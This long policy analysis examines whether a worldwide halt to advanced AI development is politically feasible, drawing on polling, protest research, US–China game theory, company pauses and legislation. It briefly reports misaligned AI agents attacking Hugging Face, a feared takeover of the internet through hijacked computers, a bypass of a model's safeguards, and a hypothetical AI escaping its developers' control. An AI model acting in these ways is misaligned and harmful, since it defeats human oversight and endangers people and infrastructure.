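| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Support for a pause on some large-scale AI research, with a neutral option | 51% in favour, 25% against |
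| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until someone proves it safe and controllable |

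The last question is the closest to containment but also the easiest to agree with, because it makes proof of safety the condition, and few people would say they want superhuman AI before anyone knows it is safe. The institute that paid for the poll was also campaigning for a ban. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found a smaller majority for a much milder measure. More recently, Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent of American voters supported a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI.

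None of the questions in the table mentioned the drawbacks of a halt. A respondent who favours a ban on superintelligence may not accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, prison for researchers or delayed cures for disease. Someone could also agree with the Gallup option on rules without wanting a pause. The polls are good evidence that voters would accept stricter regulation, but weaker evidence that they would still support a halt after opponents had advertised against it for a few years.

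How strongly people feel also matters. If 64 per cent of American adults oppose building superhuman AI before it is proven safe, that is about 170 million people. A march in San Francisco in November drew around 150. Most people never demonstrate about anything, so the low turnout is weaker evidence than it seems, but it suggests that few opponents yet consider AI urgent.

A worldwide halt would also need support outside the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese government depends less on public opinion than the American one, but these figures suggest it would face little popular pressure to stop.

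### Whether disruptive protest helps moderate groups

Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI by making it look reasonable by comparison, or harm it by making the whole cause look extreme. Researchers have tested both possibilities on other movements. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people read about or watched protests for causes including animal rights and racial justice. Extreme actions such as blocking a motorway or damaging property made people identify less with the protesters and support their movement less, even when they already sympathised with the cause.

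Two years later, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in the same movement. In two online experiments on animal rights and climate change, with about 2,800 participants, the radical group's use of radical tactics increased support for the moderate group because it seemed less extreme by contrast. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. If the result applies to AI, PauseAI may gain more support from Stop AI's blockades than from that group's demand for a permanent ban.

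A real protest provides some evidence that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more strongly. The increase was small, and a UN climate conference held at the same time may have contributed to it.

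Together, these studies suggest that disruption makes the disruptive group less popular and can make a moderate group slightly more popular. This helps PauseAI only if people can tell it apart from Stop AI. Friends of the Earth had existed in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI are new, have similar names and often protest outside the same offices.

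Violent protests seem to affect voters differently from nonviolent ones. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. He found that nonviolent protests increased the Democratic vote among white people nearby, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

### Violence and the dispute over tactics

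One of lc's readers, thinking of the assassinations of Iranian scientists, asked people not to harm AI researchers. lc had not proposed harming them. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years may conclude that violence is justified, and every organisation that spreads this warning has to take that risk into account.

In November 2025, according to City Journal, Stop AI said that its co-founder Sam Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's money, and that others feared he meant to use the weapon against employees of AI companies. He then disappeared. Police received a call about a man making threats near an OpenAI office, though it was unclear whether this was Kirchner, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. He was still missing the following April, when Fortune (2026) reported that Stop AI had removed both him and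 Reichstadter in 2025.

On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and shots followed within three days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, writes that the authorities blamed the first attack on hatred of AI. Prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder. He had joined PauseAI's public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that none explicitly called for violence, but that the group had flagged one as ambiguous. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and posted nothing more after the group said yes.

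All the main organisations condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejects intimidation and harassment as well as violence, and its American volunteers must sign a promise to obey the law. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent, although its blockades break the law. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). These positions appear sincere, and they are also prudent. A murder committed in its name would badly damage a movement that asks the public to trust its judgement about extinction, and killing one executive would not stop a company from training models.

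People who worry about AI also disagree about whether to build a mass movement. Most have historically preferred what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game", working behind the scenes with companies and governments, but some activists now want to copy the climate movement and seek broad public support. lc's readers had the same dispute in 2022, and there is now more evidence on each side. Turner's failure at Google counts against relying on influence inside companies, at least when a company badly wants something. The attacks in San Francisco show one risk of mobilising frightened people, and the crowds are still too small to show whether mobilisation works.

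Both approaches have led campaigners to seek legislation. Turner ended his campaign inside Google by calling for laws, and Stop AI is moving its demonstrations from company offices to San Francisco's City Hall because, as Kaufmyn put it, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". City supervisors have no authority over a training run in Texas, and Congress has none over developers in China, so the same reasoning implies that campaigners would also need to persuade Congress and the Chinese government.

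## Political and institutional obstacles

The American and Chinese governments would both have to agree to a worldwide halt in AI development, and each has reasons to continue even if it fears AI. AI companies face a similar problem among themselves, but a government could pass a law binding all of them, whereas nobody can pass a law that binds both the United States and China.

### Why each side prefers to continue

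In Grace's game, both players know how dangerous AI is and each can see what the other does. A variant, again with invented numbers, drops both assumptions, because the American and Chinese governments may disagree about the danger and neither can see everything the other is building.

Suppose AI is worth 2 points each to the United States and China if both develop it. If only one continues, it gets 6 points because it also gains an advantage, and the other loses 4. If both stop, each gets 0. If either continues, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that takes 20 points from each country. When *p* is 20 per cent, this lowers each country's expected payoff by 4 points unless both stop. The table lists the American payoff first.

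| | China continues | China stops |
|---|---|---|
| US continues | −2, −2 | +2, −8 |
| US stops | −8, +2 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by continuing whether China continues (−2 rather than −8) or stops (+2 rather than 0). The same is true for China. Both therefore continue and get −2, although each would get 0 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With these payoffs, the dilemma exists only when *p* is between 10 and 30 per cent. Below 10 per cent, both countries would rather race than halt, so there is nothing for diplomats to solve. Above 30 per cent, a country would no longer want to continue alone, and a joint halt would hold if each side trusted the other. But a country does better to continue against a rival that continues at any level of danger, because the rival exposes it to the catastrophe anyway. (If a second racer made the catastrophe more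 likely, stopping alone would look better.)

A shared fear of catastrophe therefore helps only if each side expects the other to stop. A government that puts the danger at 50 per cent should still continue if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will carry on in secret. One sceptical government is also enough to prevent a halt. If Chinese leaders put the danger at 5 per cent, they will continue whatever the United States does, and American leaders who know this will continue too.

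Verification can solve the dilemma in the middle range. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating country with probability *q*, after which the other country would resume and both would be back in the race. Cheating is then worth

(6 − 20*p*) − 4*q*

points, compared with 0 for honesty. At a danger of 25 per cent, inspectors need to catch more than a quarter of cheats to make honesty the better choice. At 20 per cent they need to catch more than half, and at 10 per cent even near-certain detection would not be enough without some further penalty. The less governments fear AI, the better the inspections have to be. This is awkward for the MIRI draft, because the search for small hidden clusters is its weakest part.

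### What the companies stand to lose

OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion by late September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios, and Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, or twenty times its yearly revenue. Investors pay that much only if they expect a company to grow a great deal. Under a halt, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models but would lose much of that expected growth.

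Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what other companies did. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in the game above would choose the same policy if it expected its rivals to continue. A company that thinks careful developers should stay in front can defend the change, but rivals can no longer count on Anthropic to stop first.

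Even so, both companies stopped some of their work later that year, after the security breaches of the summer.

| Announced | Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
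| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

These pauses show that a company can interrupt very valuable work when its own systems alarm it, but they fell far short of a halt. The August pauses covered particular kinds of training and lasted only weeks. The September one was much broader, but it applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, and OpenAI alone would decide when the new safeguards were good enough. No rival had to stop at the same time. A company that leads its nearest Chinese competitor by about six months can also lose a few weeks and stay ahead, so the pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do if stopping meant falling behind.

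### Pacing instead of pausing

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

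Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be confinement, since the more capable systems would still exist.

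Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He dismissed the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain only about six months by slowing down on its own. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would try to protect the American lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protecting models against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. These measures would give American companies more time to spend on safety without China's consent, but they would also give China a reason to see the third step as an attempt to keep it behind.

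The second step has a legal problem, because American competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he rejected stopping or pausing AI development more firmly than before, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing this.

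The last reason matters most. If nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, the world gains little when a careful company builds it before an authoritarian state does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that good practice can make the risks very small. Zvi also objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to set an example, because a company that races to superintelligence to show others how to build it safely also draws them into the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. The two men disagree mainly about whether alignment can be solved with care and moderate delay, and the same question divides pessimists from most of the industry.

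### What Washington has done

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including today's chatbots. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge.

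The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it created no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it might later be sensible to make these commitments compulsory. Even if the accord became law, it would not limit how capable a model could be, so a company could comply fully and still train a superintelligence.

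The vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Earlier orders had taken the same approach. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June, under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Its report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by early February 2027.

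Trump has warned about AI's risks but has not supported a binding limit on it. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed it led China by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA reports that in Shenzhen two months later he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology and called it "almost completely good", but also said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." His estimate of the lead weakens his case against slowing down, because a country that is a year ahead could pause for six months and still be ahead.

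### The June order against Anthropic

A US government order briefly took two frontier models off the market in June 2026, though accounts differ on what it required. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), written the day it received the order, describes a narrower directive that used export controls to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not immediately check the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users.

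The other evidence supports Anthropic's version. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) also concludes that the government did not order a general shutdown. The shutdown was still a foreseeable result of the order.

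The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the flaws found using the bypass were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both models.

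The episode shows that an American administration can, without a new law, make a company withdraw a model within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it an escalation in the use of export controls. The episode is much weaker evidence that the government could carry out a halt, because the order restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training others. Export controls apply when technology goes abroad or reaches a foreign national, so they are poorly suited to stopping a training run by American citizens in an American data centre. They could still slow domestic training, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers. But an outright ban on large training runs would have a much stronger legal basis if Congress passed a law.

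Anthropic complied but complained, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. A halt would need such a process even more than a recall does, because it would have to survive years of lawsuits from companies with a great deal of money at stake.

### Congress and the bill to ban superintelligence

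The closest thing to such a law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

The Standard reports that the House version of the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The threshold is ten times the cap in the MIRI draft, and companies could go on training systems below it as before. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold each year, presumably to keep up with better training methods.

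Superintelligence is harder to define. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard describes the House definition as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A court might decide that the summary's wording covers models already on sale, but the stricter House wording, as The Standard describes it, probably would not. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities had gone too far.

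The penalties resemble those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to operate. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Without those agreements, the ban would apply only in the United States, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider a ban in one country useful. They might still value it as an offer to China, since the United States would have bound itself first.

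In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Both versions are still in committee and will expire when this Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in the next one. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants her party to make a pause and a ban its top priorities. She cited an essay in which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a vastly smarter superintelligence.

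Even with a better result for the Democrats, the main obstacle would be Trump's veto, which he holds until his term ends in January 2029 and which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. The bill therefore needs either his support or that of a large number of Republicans. Voters' worries about AI may not win that support. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed, but the main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

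### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May summit raised hopes of regular talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited it with making discussion of AI more pragmatic, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

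At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said he was not looking to open American AI to China while the United States was ahead, which leaves little room for the inspections that a halt would need.

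An incident channel lets one government warn another that something has gone wrong, which could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack. Unlike arms control, it does not limit what either side may do beforehand or provide a way to check, so both can keep training models as fast as they like. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path in which such a channel is one of the early steps, and neither government has announced the later ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear weapons until 1972, by which time the Soviet arsenal had roughly tripled.

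The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little in writing. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. President Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it, which makes it harder to deny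 than the 2026 one.

Neither understanding restricts training, and the dispute over chips got worse. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. *Global Times* quotes a Chinese scholar who wants the United States to correct this before relations deteriorate. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that tighter American chip restrictions took effect on the day the presidents met, and that Beijing's official summary did not mention chip controls. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

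### What Beijing says it wants

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' progress, clearly a reference to American chip controls. In 2025 Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, to set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports the proposal and says the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

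Officially, China is more willing than the United States to accept international rules on AI. But it wants those rules to widen access to the technology, and a halt would preserve American companies' lead. A Chinese official could support human control of AI, a new international organisation and faster Chinese development without contradiction.

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay by Alberto, quotes an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump similarly said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. Each side can therefore explain any support from the other for a slowdown as an attempt to gain an advantage, whether or not the danger is real.

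Amodei's proposal is easy to read this way because it combines talks with tighter chip controls. Under the Baruch Plan, too, the weaker side would have had to make the first concessions. The United States could instead offer to relax the chip controls, licensing some supervised sales if China accepted inspectors. This is close to what the MIRI draft offers its members. An American government would have to use its strongest advantage to obtain a halt instead of to win the race.

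### Institutions that do not exist

If Trump and Xi agreed to a halt tomorrow, they would have nobody to run it. The nearest thing to an inspectorate for AI is the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. These evaluators could learn a great deal about how a company trains its models. But they are private organisations that work at declared sites, and they can't enter a company without its permission or search a warehouse in another country.

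A public inspectorate takes time to create. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work more than three and a half years later, in July 1957. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had spent a decade discussing atomic inspection. The United States and China have less experience of this kind to draw on, because they have never signed a treaty limiting each other's nuclear weapons. Both admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a useful precedent, though neither country regards chemical plants as the key to future military power.

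Even modest joint bodies have been slow to start work. Trump and Xi set up a Board of Trade in May 2026 to manage trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive. It held its first meeting in November, by video conference, and its working group on agriculture had still not met.

The United States also lacks legal authority. It can control chip exports, but no general law lets officials register every large cluster at home or forbid a company to train a model. The Sanders–Casar bill would supply much of this authority. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a department that could inspect powerful models, refuse permission to develop them and order dangerous systems to be disconnected or disabled. A ban on research would be harder to enact, because it would face the same constitutional doubts as the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons design. The Chinese government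 faces fewer legal restraints, but foreigners would find it harder to confirm that it was enforcing its own rules.

An agreement would also have to outlast the people who signed it. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can avoid that by making an executive agreement, as Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a later president can abandon it just as easily. A president can also abandon a treaty the Senate has approved, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A halt meant to last for decades would have to survive at least five American presidential elections, and probably a change of leadership in China.

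No obvious body could settle disputes in the meantime. American officials would not trust a Chinese-designed body in Shanghai, and Chinese officials would not trust auditors hired by American companies. The United Nations has members from both camps, but the Trump administration opposes regulation by international bodies. With the vetoes in the MIRI draft, neither country would have to trust the organisation, but the organisation could not act against either of them.

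### Whether a shock would change this

Advocates of a halt reply that what is politically possible can change quickly. Germany began closing its reactors within days of the Fukushima accident. In 2020, governments took only weeks to close schools and shops, which they would never have considered before the pandemic. On a smaller scale, no head of a leading AI company was asking for an industry-wide slowdown before the summer of 2026, but by the end of September several had endorsed one and a bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress.

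The summer's attack on Hugging Face has so far led only to mild measures: temporary pauses, a voluntary accord and a channel for reporting incidents. The attack injured nobody and cost little, and a worse incident might well lead to stronger measures. But a greater shock does not guarantee restraint, since the United States and the Soviet Union responded to Hiroshima by building thousands of bombs.

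Whether a shock leads to restraint probably depends on what people think caused it. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and killed people, governments might conclude that nobody should build a stronger one. They would be more likely to conclude that they needed a stronger one themselves if a rival government had ordered its AI to disable a power grid. When the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry to compete. The cause of a real incident could be unclear, and each government would have an interest in blaming the other. The new incident channel could help if officials on both sides used it honestly.

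The other difficulty is that political institutions move slowly, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If the IAEA is a guide, an inspectorate proposed after a disaster would open more than three years later, while Amodei expects dangerous capabilities to grow within months. Governments would therefore have to start preparing laws, chip registers and trained inspectors before a disaster, but they have little reason to pay for these while nothing has gone badly wrong.

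Without that preparation, the two governments could still order their largest data centres to switch off, and neither would need an inspectorate to begin. Satellites and electricity records could confirm much of the shutdown within days. But it would also cut off the AI services that businesses and hospitals already use, so pressure to restart would build from the first week, when the search for smaller sites would have hardly begun.
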